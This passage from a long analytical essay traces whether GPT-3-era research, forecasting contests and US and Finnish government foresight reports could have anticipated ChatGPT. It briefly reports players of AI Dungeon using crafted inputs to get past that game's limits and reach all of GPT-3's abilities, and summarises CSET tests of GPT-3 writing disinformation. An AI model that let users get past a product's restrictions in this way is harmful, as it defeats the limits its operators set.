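The decline wasn't perfectly smooth, since people did better against a model with 760 million parameters than against one with 350 million, but the overall direction is clear. In a second test, with articles of about 500 words, people again scored 52% against GPT-3. Only 12% of judgements were correct for its most convincing article, about a split in the United Methodist Church. The articles were short and the judges were untrained, but later work suggests that practice would not have helped much. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of the research, reports that people given special instructions and examples still reached only about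 55%. *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) describes a 2021 experiment that extended the test to stories and recipes, where GPT-3's text was again harder to identify than GPT-2's.

Brown and colleagues described GPT-3's weaknesses at length. It contradicted itself and lost coherence in long passages. It had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. On some tests, such as deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it did little better than chance. It was also expensive and inconvenient to run, which they said might limit its practical use. This could have led a reader to doubt that any company would soon offer such a model to the public for free.

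Two other passages look significant now. Brown and colleagues included "fraudulent academic essay writing" in a list of possible misuses, two and a half years before it became one of the main public worries about ChatGPT. They also suggested learning goals from humans and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning to get past the limits of pure text prediction, and OpenAI later used this method for InstructGPT and ChatGPT. Both are brief remarks in a very long paper, and a reader in 2020 had no particular reason to dwell on them.

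The paper caused less stir than GPT-2 had. Gwern, a pseudonymous independent writer, recalled in the 2022 retrospective *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the paper appeared "to no fanfare and much scoffing", and that most people thought OpenAI had wasted a lot of money on moderate gains. Gwern had been an early believer in large models and might have remembered the scoffing as more widespread than it was. But Gwern wrote this before ChatGPT came out, so its success can't have influenced the memory.

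GPT-3 reached ordinary readers later in 2020, when the Guardian published an opinion piece the model had drafted. Few of them could try the model themselves, because OpenAI had opened its API only to people it approved. An official who wanted to see what the model could do had to apply or know someone with access.

### The signals of 2021

In 2021 researchers showed that the same method worked for more than prose. In January OpenAI presented DALL-E, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021) describes how one program compresses each picture into a grid of 32 by 32 tokens, each with 8,192 possible values. The caption, also in tokens, goes in front, and a model of the same general type as GPT-3 learns to predict the whole sequence one token at a time. Given a new caption, the model continues with picture tokens, which the first program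 turns back into an image. *Illiterate DALL-E Learns to Compose* (2021), by a group working on a related system, said DALL-E could handle fairly arbitrary rearrangements of the words in a prompt. DALL-E was evidence that GPT-3's success was not limited to English text, and its pictures were easier to show to government ministers than graphs of prediction error.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public code. The team gave it short programming problems and checked the answers by running them. Codex solved 28.8% on the first try, while a GPT model of the same size without the extra training on code solved none. Further training on correct solutions raised the figure to 37.7%. A version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers as they type. Codex was the first of these results to come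 with a product that people used at work, although only specialists had a use for it.

A group at Georgetown University worked on the question that had dominated the press since GPT-2. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington, published CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* in May 2021. OpenAI had given the researchers free access to GPT-3, and they tried it on six tasks from real disinformation campaigns:

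- Writing many short messages on a theme, such as climate change denial. GPT-3 excelled at this with little human help.
- Writing a medium-length story from a headline. It did well, and fine-tuning made it more consistent.
- Rewriting a news article with a different slant. It did reasonably well, in what the researchers called a small study.
- Inventing new conspiracy theories. It easily copied the style of QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, but the researchers couldn't tell how followers would respond.
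- Writing messages to inflame particular religious or racial groups. A person working with GPT-3 could produce credible ones in minutes.
- Changing people's minds. After reading five short messages against sanctions on China, twice as large a share of survey respondents opposed them.

The last result is striking, but humans had selected the five messages, and a survey can't show whether the change lasted. CSET concluded that GPT-3 would help propagandists rather than replace them. The researchers also judged that China and Russia could build a similar system, but didn't know whether either would choose to.

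The disinformation experiments were the easiest work of these years for officials to come across. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) covered them on the day of publication. Route Fifty's *Report Highlights How AI Could Amplify Future Disinformation Campaigns* (2021) summarised them for readers in American state and local government, and Breaking Defense (2021) was still covering them for the defence industry in September. An American official who followed only the trade press could therefore have known by the autumn of 2021 that a machine could write persuasive text on demand. But these articles described a weapon that foreign governments might use, and would not have prepared anyone for a service that citizens would use themselves.

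Other researchers thought the field was moving too fast and overstating its results. In March 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". "Stochastic Parrots" argued that a language model strings words together according to how often they occur together, without regard to meaning, and that readers supply the sense. It also objected to the energy these models consume and to the prejudices in their training data. The paper was unusually well known because Gebru had left Google in December 2020 in a dispute over a draft. (She said the company had fired her, and Google said she had resigned.) A policymaker could have concluded from the paper that language models should be regulated or, though the paper did not say this, that a program without understanding would never be able to do much.

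In August, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) at Stanford published the year's most thorough warning, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. It had more than 100 contributors and included chapters on healthcare, law, education, misuse and economics. They coined the term "foundation model" for models, such as GPT-3 and DALL-E, that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. They called the rise of these models a paradigm shift, and their first-page summary refers to the models' "impending widespread deployment".

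That phrase is the closest thing to a forecast of adoption in the major publications of 2021, but it covers much more than chatbots. Bommasani and colleagues noted that Google's search engine, which had 4 billion users, already relied on a language model called BERT. They expected companies to deploy foundation models partly through new products such as Copilot, and often by upgrading existing products. Such upgrades could spread the technology widely without people noticing, and governments would have had no sudden event to react to.

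The Stanford group also wrote that the effects of a particular system with particular users are easier to think through than those of a model that others may adapt in unforeseen ways, which makes the technology harder to regulate. They added that nobody had specifically trained GPT-3 to learn from a prompt or expected that it would. The EU's draft AI Act did not handle such models well, as several organisations warned Brussels the same month.

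### Early predictions and reasons for doubt

A few people drew much stronger conclusions than the academic literature did. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern argued that neural networks, the type of program behind GPT-3, develop new abilities as they take in more data and computation, and that even GPT-3 was trivially small compared with what the world could afford. If so, most of the progress was still to come, and money would be enough to get it. Gwern admitted being surprised, like most people, that such a large increase in size had not run into diminishing returns. (This is compatible with the diminishing gains in loss in the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues, because Gwern was referring to what the models could do.) So even one of the most enthusiastic observers was somewhat surprised by GPT-3's capabilities in May 2020, and changed their mind after reading the GPT-3 paper, as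 any government analyst could have done.

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a post on an internet forum, extended the trends in the scores of the eight models in the GPT-3 paper to larger models. Its author cautioned that the scaling laws don't directly give these projections, because answering test questions is a different task from predicting the next token. A foresight unit could have done the same with a spreadsheet and the public data.

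The sceptics had also read the papers closely. *larger language models may disappoint you*, another forum post, set out the enthusiasts' argument, which starts from the premise that loss will keep falling, and then disputed what would follow. Its author predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 or even GPT-2 was not. They would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but would remain weak at it compared with their other abilities, and "little will come of it". This proved a poor forecast of capabilities, but the same list of predictions included people making "wonderful new things" with the models. A sceptic about machine intelligence in 2021 could therefore still expect good products, which is a reason not to infer people's views on adoption from their views on capability.

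The best-known prediction of the period is *What 2026 looks like*, which the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo posted in August 2021. He wrote the most plausible history of 2022 he could think of, then assumed it had happened and wrote 2023, and so on up to 2026. For 2022 he described companies fine-tuning large models into chatbots that people would enjoy talking to and even pay for, but that were erratic and not useful for anything very important. This describes ChatGPT's first weeks well, at least as its critics saw it. But he presented the chatbots as an amusing product and gave no hint that school systems and parliaments would be arguing about one within months.

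Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* later said that Kokotajlo "got it all right", before listing some exceptions. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, had worked with Kokotajlo on another forecast, so he was not a neutral judge. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* also returned to the essay, but there Kokotajlo was evaluating his own predictions. There is also a selection effect, since people rarely go back to praise the forecasts from 2021 that turned out badly. Still, the essay shows that someone with no secret information could use published research to predict something close to ChatGPT more than a year before its release.

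These writers published on personal websites and specialist forums. A horizon scanner who relied on the usual sources would have missed nearly all of them. A scanner who did find them would have needed a reason to trust a pseudonymous essayist over a chief scientist at Salesforce.

Alexander also lists some predictions that Kokotajlo got wrong. Kokotajlo expected American restrictions on chip exports to China in 2024 and an AI that could beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that, in Alexander's judgement, did not happen. The newspapers had warned of such propaganda in 2019, and so had CSET in 2021. Officials were more likely to have heard about this use of language models than any other, but it was slower to arrive than the chatbots.

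## What the scaling results could not predict

In August 2021 a research group led by Jacob Steinhardt offered prizes to professional forecasters for predicting how well AI would do on a set of hard maths problems by the following June. The forecasters expected the best system to solve 12.7% of the problems, but *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that it solved 50.3%. If professionals with money at stake could miss by so much on a public test with a fixed date, it seems harsh to expect civil servants to have foreseen ChatGPT.

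There is also a more basic reason to think ChatGPT's capabilities were hard to foresee. Scaling laws forecast a model's loss, but they don't forecast how well it will do what chatbot users want, such as writing a letter, translating a text or producing working code. Kaplan and colleagues touched on this in 2020.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argued nine months before ChatGPT's launch that large models combine a predictable loss with unpredictable abilities, much as seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a given day. Ganguli, Hernandez and their colleagues worked at Anthropic, and several of them had helped write the GPT-3 and scaling-law papers.

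Their clearest example is three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters gave the correct answer less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the full model, with 175 billion, was right 80% of the time. An analyst who had tested only the small versions could reasonably have concluded that language models can't add.

Scores on other tests jumped similarly. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams, from high-school to postgraduate level, on which guessing earns 25%. Gopher, a model from the AI company DeepMind, scored below 30% in every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters and 60% in its full version, with 280 billion. When Google roughly doubled the size of a model that writes computer programs, the share of its programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13%, after the previous hundredfold increase in size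 had made very little difference.

The loss can stay smooth through all this because it is an average over a great deal of text, and any one task is a tiny part of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If a larger model raises the probability it gives those tokens from 1% to 80%, its loss on them falls from 4.6 to 0.2. But this lowers its average loss over the whole text by only about 0.0004, too little to notice on a graph where the loss is around 2.

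Even the developers may not know what a finished model can do until someone types the right request. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for it. Players found that suitable inputs could get it to discuss any topic, which gave them backdoor access to all of GPT-3's abilities. A government laboratory with complete access to GPT-3 in 2020 would also have had to guess which of countless possible requests were worth trying.

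*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., June 2022) called these jumps emergent abilities, meaning abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have. It concluded that nobody can predict them simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. If this is right, even an official who understood GPT-2 perfectly could not have predicted from it what its successors could do.

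### Whether the jumps are real

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) explains their point with a score that behaves like x^n. A few measurements of such a score can look like a sudden leap even though x has risen steadily. Many tests produce scores like this because they give a mark only for a completely correct answer.

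Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability p, regardless of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. Here are the results for five imaginary models, each larger than the last:

| Model | Chance of getting one token right | Loss per token | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
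| B | 60% | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| C | 70% | 0.36 | 3% |
| D | 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| E | 90% | 0.11 | 35% |

The chance of getting a token right rises by ten percentage points with each model. Someone who marked only whole answers would see almost no ability in the first three models and then a sharp rise.

This weakens the case for capability surprise. A researcher who had measured models A, B and C token by token could have extended the line to 90% and calculated the 35% in advance. But they would have needed to choose the right task beforehand and see the probabilities inside the model. The jump is still real for users, because they need the whole answer. A tax bill with one wrong digit is wrong, so model E can often do a job that model C almost never can.

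Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, object that some measures improve smoothly because they reward changes unrelated to the ability being tested. An example is the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, so lower is better. On a test with four options per question and the correct answers spread evenly among them, a model that is always certain of the first option averages 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores half that, 0.75, even though it is no better at picking the correct answer.

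Du and colleagues still found jumps when they used measures they consider fairer. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports their conclusion that an ability appears once a model's loss falls below a certain level, and that continuous measures don't remove this threshold. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also rejects the claim that the jumps "evaporate" under a different measure. It cites several tasks that don't fit the claim, including modular arithmetic (the kind used for hours on a clock) and translation between French and English.

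Both sides seem to be partly right. Some jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and others remain when the measure changes, but a forecaster in 2020 could not have used either finding to list future abilities. If Du and colleagues are right about thresholds, the forecaster would have needed to know which abilities had thresholds near the loss that the next model would reach. Researchers generally locate a threshold by training models on both sides of it.

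Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, made the same complaint when OpenAI published a series of loss figures in November 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that nobody on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would fall where". This is a little unfair to the forum writer who extended GPT-3's test scores to larger models, but that writer had to start from existing tests and so could not have included an ability that nobody had thought to test.

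### What human feedback changed

Addition improved because the models grew, but ChatGPT was pleasant to use largely because of the training on human feedback that OpenAI had introduced with InstructGPT. A small InstructGPT model had 135 times fewer parameters than the full GPT-3, so according to the scaling formula its loss should have been about 45% higher. An analyst who ranked the two models by predicted loss would have put GPT-3 first, but contractors preferred the small InstructGPT.

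Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss still does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes later, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

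InstructGPT was foreseeable in outline. The GPT-3 paper had hinted at its method, training a model on people's preferences. Later in 2020, OpenAI published "Learning to summarize from human feedback", in which a fairly small model trained this way wrote summaries that readers preferred to those of a model about ten times its size. Someone who knew this work had good reason to expect OpenAI to try the method on other tasks.

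The size of the improvement was harder to predict. Summarising a post is one well-defined task, while customers of a general system may ask for anything from a poem to an explanation of the Moon landing. The method might have improved the answers to some of these requests and made others worse. The scaling laws did not help, because their formulas had no term for contractors' rankings of answers.

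The InstructGPT paper and the percentages it reported were public by the end of January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out, so from then on nobody had to predict the capability. Whether it was surprising depends partly on when the observer had last looked at published results.

### The forecasters' record

Steinhardt's contest is useful because it recorded people's expectations before the event. It ran on Hypermind, a platform for professional forecasters, and covered four tests. For each test, forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score any AI system would have reached by 30 June 2022, and did the same for the three following years. Each test had a $5,000 prize pool, and the scoring rule paid forecasters best for stating their true beliefs.

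| Test | What it measures | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from maths contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Understanding of short videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognition of pictures altered to fool the program | 70.4% | somewhat lower than forecast |

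The forecasters had set their central estimates for the two language results too low, and they had also thought scores that high were very unlikely.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution they could enter, which may have made them look more certain than they were. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a good record, commented on Steinhardt's post that he would have given more weight to high MATH scores without this limit. He still thought there was a 90% chance that the real result would have been above his 95th percentile. He was less sure about MMLU, where he saw a 40% chance that a wider range would have included the result.

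A separate forecast had no such limit. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict AI's MATH score for 2026. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that AI would score higher in 2026 than it actually did in 2022.

Researchers in the field would probably have made worse forecasts. Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that the Hypermind forecasts for MATH looked surprisingly high to him, though he considered himself more optimistic about progress than most of his colleagues. When his group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he recalled that the other experts he talked to had also underestimated progress.

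Two facts make the error on MATH look less dramatic. Google announced the 50.3% result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due, so the error would have been much smaller if the announcement had come a day later. The forecasters had also predicted a score of just over 50% for June 2025, so they expected AI to reach this level, but three years later than it did.

The forecasters also had little evidence to work from. At the time, the best score on MATH was 6.9%, and the MATH paper had found that scores rose only slowly as models grew. The published results came from GPT-2 and GPT-3 and, as one reader of Steinhardt's post noted, did not use two techniques that later proved important: getting a model to write out its reasoning, and having it attempt a problem many times and choose the most common answer. Google's model used both.

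A small gain in reliability can also make a large difference on this kind of problem. A model that gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time will finish without a mistake in 11% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will do so in 60%. But the same reader suggested that the forecasters could have taken the simple precaution of checking how fast scores had risen on earlier tests. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess a passage's last word, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. A careful forecaster who knew of a few such cases might have given a 40-point jump a small but respectable probability.

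A larger group made similar errors in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions on many subjects) spent four months making forecasts, arguing with one another and revising their answers. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

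By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI. The table adds the surprise in bits.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% (3.4 bits) | 21.4% (2.2 bits) |
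| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% (3.8 bits) | 25% (2.0 bits) |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% (2.3 bits) | 43.5% (1.2 bits) |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% (5.4 bits) | 8.6% (3.5 bits) |

The Olympiad is an annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters gave AI roughly a 2 to 3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by then. The surprising MATH result had been public for four months when they submitted their final answers.

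The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions, so the superforecasters' worse results on AI don't mean they were poor forecasters. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slow changes or unlikely events that did not happen.

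Four outcomes in AI are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they all depended on the same progress in language models, and someone who underestimated that progress would have got all four wrong. Still, forecasters have continued to guess too low since ChatGPT. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster found by early March that one of the AI predictions they had made in mid-January 2026 already seemed clearly too conservative.

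These records support the view that able people often underestimated AI, but they are less informative about ChatGPT itself. MATH and the Olympiad test long chains of exact reasoning, which the first ChatGPT did badly and most of its users did not need. Neither forecasting contest's published results include a question about when a chatbot could write a passable school essay, and a forecaster in mid-2022 could already have looked up the answer.

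### A break in the loss trend

The rate at which loss changes can also shift, even though loss was supposed to be the predictable part. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published loss figures for the company's pretrained models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he said he wanted other developers to publish theirs too, as a basis for shared safety standards.

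*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, and by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, from February 2026. This means that the probability a model typically gave to the right token grew by about 2% a year before February 2026 and has grown by about 17% a year since.

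People disagree about the cause. The internet commenter gw argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years' worth of research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the graph's shape might come from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says OpenAI acknowledges that its sample was small. He also notes a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how the models divide text into tokens.

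Whatever the cause, the break doesn't contradict the scaling laws. The laws relate loss to a model's size, data and computation, while this graph relates it to the date. If a company suddenly spends ten times as much on computation, its models move faster along the same curve. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, said he would love to see OpenAI's graph redrawn with computation in place of dates, which would help settle the matter.

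Researchers can also get better results than the curve predicts by finding better methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public recipes and datasets of different years from 2019 to 2025. They estimate that better data made computation 12 times more effective over that period, and that better model designs made it 3.7 times more effective. The 2020 formulas described the methods of their day, so they could not predict these gains.

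Loss has also understated OpenAI's progress. Mowshowitz points out that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of the company's improvement in that time came from training after the pretraining stage. In those years, AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of its four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

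Nobody in government in 2022 could have known any of this. A forecaster who had the right formula in 2020 would still have needed to guess how much companies would spend and what their researchers would invent.

### Direction, date and detail

The direction of progress was the easiest thing to foresee. Larger models had kept improving, companies could afford to build them, and even the forecasters who underestimated the MATH result had expected the score to nearly double within a year. An official who doubted in 2021 that language models would become much more useful would have been disagreeing with most of the published evidence.

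Dates were much harder to predict. Well-paid forecasters with good records were wrong by three years on the MATH benchmark, and the scaling laws include no dates. So an official who in 2020 expected something like ChatGPT in 2026 made an ordinary mistake. The same estimate in the spring of 2022 would have been odd, because OpenAI's customers were already using InstructGPT.

How predictable a specific ability was depended largely on whether a model had already shown it. No one could have predicted from GPT-2's loss that a later model would write computer programs or add three-digit numbers. But GPT-3 had done sums and written convincing articles by 2020, Codex had written programs by 2021, and InstructGPT was answering plain requests by January 2022. ChatGPT put these abilities together on a free website and added few new ones. A 2019 foresight report that left out chatbots is therefore easier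 to excuse than one from the summer of 2022, whose writers could have opened an OpenAI account and tried most of what ChatGPT would later do.

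## What government foresight reports said before ChatGPT

Foresight reports often rely on older evidence than their publication dates suggest. The European Commission published *100 Radical Innovation Breakthroughs for the future* in June 2019, four months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. But the researchers had gathered their main evidence in autumn 2017 and spring 2018, so it could not have included GPT-2. Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues give these dates in *Radical Technology Inquirer* (2022), an article on the Finnish method that the Commission's project adapted.

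Two other reports were developed before GPT-3. Florence Gaub, a security researcher, was the lead author of *Global Trends to 2030* (Gaub, 2019) for ESPAS, the foresight system that the EU's institutions share. It was published in April 2019, two months after GPT-2. At NATO, Reding and Eaton drew on the knowledge of some 6,000 scientists, engineers and analysts for *Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040*. According to NATO, they assessed technologies, including AI, that the alliance's leaders had endorsed in December 2019, almost six months before the GPT-3 paper. It would be unreasonable to expect much about GPT-3 in any of these reports.

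The US National Intelligence Council had more time to consider GPT-3. The technology chapter of its *Global Trends 2040*, published in 2021, mentions the rapid development of effective COVID-19 vaccines. The first trial results showing that such a vaccine worked came in November 2020, so the council's analysts were still revising the chapter more than five months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper.

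The Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future published work both before and after GPT-3. In 2018 it issued a long study of 100 technologies, which appeared in English as Linturi and Kuusi's *Societal transformation 2018–2037* (2019). In the first half of 2021 it adopted two statements that discuss GPT-3, one on foreign and security policy and the other, the *Statement of the Committee TuVL 3/2021 vp* (2021), on the EU's foresight work. In March 2022 it published a book by Finnish AI researchers, *Tekoälyratkaisut tänään ja tulevaisuudessa* ("AI solutions today and in the future") (Ailisto, Myllymäki and colleagues, 2022).

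The table compares the American chapter with the Finnish work on five points. The last column draws mainly on the committee's foreword to the book.

| | Linturi and Kuusi, 2018 | National Intelligence Council, technology chapter, 2021 | Committee for the Future, two statements, 2021 | Ailisto and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models or machine-written text | Speech recognition, speech synthesis and interpreting, ranked eighth of 100 technologies | None, though it covers voice recognition and faked video | GPT-3 by name, after a live test | A chapter on AI that reads, writes and converses, and an account of the GPT-3 test |
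| AI as general-purpose | Neural networks ranked first, as a spur to many other technologies | Single-task systems, and possible human-level AI at an unclear date | GPT-3 as a threat on social media and as an aid to foresight | AI in healthcare, cities, science and public services |
| Date or likelihood | 2037 for the whole list | "By 2040" for the main benefits | Millions of simultaneous conversations "not far away" | A change already under way |
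| Mass use by the public | Several technologies to affect everyday life more than the internet and smartphones had | AI in almost every aspect of life | Large numbers of people talking to machines, often without realising it | AI entering daily life and work at an accelerating pace |
| Political reaction | 100 legislative objectives to ease adoption | Adoption may outpace regulation and cause political divisions | Calls for further analysis and a European research programme | A warning against legal definitions that technology outgrows |

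Every column includes a forecast that AI would reach ordinary life. The forecasts differed much more in how well they described the kind of AI that would do so first. Documents from two countries can't represent governments in general, and Finland is unusual because its government has been sending parliament reports on the future for nearly 30 years.

### The American report

"Global Trends 2040" closely examined AI, biotechnology, and materials and manufacturing, three areas of technology chosen after consultations with technology leaders. It described AI as ranging from narrow AI, designed to solve specific problems, to artificial general intelligence, a possible future system that could match or exceed a human's ability to understand and learn.

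A chart in the chapter illustrates this with a timeline from 1970 to 2060. Its examples of narrow AI, labelled "perform one specific task", are aeroplane autopilots, antilock brakes, email spam filters, voice recognition, facial recognition and autonomous vehicles. The chart has no examples of general intelligence, only a note that its emergence and capability are unclear.

GPT-3 doesn't fit in either category. It could translate, answer trivia questions and write short news articles, so it wasn't limited to one task, but it clearly couldn't learn the way a human can. The council's definition describes a range, which leaves room for systems in between. But a senator who looked at the chart in 2021 would have seen brakes and spam filters on one side, the distant and uncertain prospect of human-like AI on the other, and nothing in between like GPT-3, the kind of system that was about to matter.

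The analysts did expect companies and other organisations to use tools such as video manipulation to improve their marketing or promote a particular story. They also thought that "real-time, manufactured or synthetic media" could distort reality on a far larger scale than existing disinformation. Synthetic media could include text, but the chapter's only examples are deepfakes and video manipulation. Like the newspaper coverage of GPT-2, the chapter gave readers reason to worry about forgeries but no reason to think about a program that helps people write letters.

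The section on AI fills only about two of the chapter's 12 pages, and those pages also have to cover jobs, privacy, ethics and war. Even an analyst who thought GPT-3 was important might not have found room for it. So its omission is weaker evidence that ChatGPT's capabilities surprised governments than it would be in a book about AI. Lack of space may not fully explain the omission, though, because the chapter does mention antilock brakes.

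The chapter's predictions about AI's social effects came closer to what happened. One heading reads "Artificial Intelligence Becoming Mainstream". The analysts wrote that AI would benefit almost every aspect of life by 2040, for example through personalised education and better software for everyday tasks. They thought the time needed to develop and deploy a technology was shrinking from decades to years, or sometimes less. They also wrote that adoption might outpace "ethical maturity and regulation", causing lasting social anxiety and political divisions.

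The analysts were writing about emerging technologies in general, including genetic engineering. Their warning that adoption "may" outpace regulation sounds with hindsight like a description of 2023, but it would have looked reasonable after almost any technology had caused trouble. It shows that they had considered the possibility of a political reaction, but not that they expected one over chatbots or expected it soon.

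A forecast for "by 2040" also leaves out how likely the forecaster thought an early date was. Suppose, with invented figures, that two analysts each gave a 90% chance to chatbots being in wide use by the end of 2040. Analyst C thought each of the 20 years from 2021 was equally likely to be the year it happened, while Analyst D put four-fifths of that 90% on the first two years. C's estimate for the end of 2022 was then 9%, and D's was 72%. When it happened by that date, C should have felt about 3.5 bits of surprise and D only about 0.5.

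### Finland's hundred technologies

The Committee for the Future began its work on radical technologies in 2012 by asking the futurist Risto Linturi and the futures researcher Osmo Kuusi to develop a method. The first edition, published in 2013, did not use the term "artificial intelligence". According to the committee's foreword to the book by Ailisto and colleagues, the nearest entry was "self-organising data", which was still at the prototype stage. Five years later, Linturi and Kuusi ranked neural networks and deep learning as the technologies that would change the world most by 2037.

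They reached this ranking by an unusual route, which Linturi and colleagues explain:

1. A group of volunteers scans published news of scientific and technical advances, a form of horizon scanning.
2. The researchers sort the findings into 100 clusters. The technologies in each promise to solve a common problem, such as making 3D printing easy enough to be commonplace.
3. They assess each cluster by its maturity, the obstacle it would remove, and the public interest and industry money it attracts.
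4. They compare the clusters with 20 areas of life, such as passenger transport. For each area they describe the present way of meeting the need and a challenger that the new technologies would make possible.
5. Interested organisations check the interpretations in seminars.

In passenger transport, for instance, the current way to travel is a private car with a driver, and the challenger is a service that uses autonomous vehicles. The method treats each new report of progress as a weak signal of a future capability. A scan like this in 2020 could have picked up GPT-3 from the many news articles about it, without anyone on the team reading a paper on scaling laws.

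Parts of the 2018 ranking look good in hindsight. Fourth place went to AI that does local work from anywhere in the world, which the committee explained as replacing human work with AI services that don't depend on location. That fairly describes some of what people now use chatbots for. Speech recognition, speech synthesis and interpreting were eighth. But robot cars were second, so an official with limited time might well have started with those.

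Linturi and Kuusi also expected these technologies to reach the public. The parliament's summary, reproduced in the Global Trends and Future Scenarios Index's *Societal Transformations 2018 to 2037*, predicts that by 2037 several of them would each affect organisations and people's everyday lives more than the internet and smartphones had. This implies mass use, since the internet and smartphones each reached billions of people. As with the American report, the date is so distant that it is hard to tell what Linturi and Kuusi expected by 2022.

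Linturi and colleagues write that they focus on early signs of new capabilities more than on past data such as how technologies have spread. Their method was not meant to estimate how quickly people would take up a particular product. Forecasters often use diffusion models, which fit a curve to the growing number of users. Linturi and colleagues reject diffusion models for long-range work because they assume that an innovation stays much the same as it spreads, which is seldom true over 20 years. ChatGPT supports this objection, because it was so much easier to use than GPT-3 that a curve fitted to GPT-3's users would have been a poor guide to ChatGPT's.

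This is a documented reason for the method's lack of detail on adoption. A team that followed the method could have noticed language models early and still had no view on whether a chatbot would take five months or five years to become popular. The article discusses timing in general terms, stating that a transformation can be gradual or come in rapid bursts and that investors usually change their behaviour before mainstream consumers do. ChatGPT only partly fits that pattern, because although Microsoft had invested in OpenAI by 2019, many other investors became interested only after the public did.

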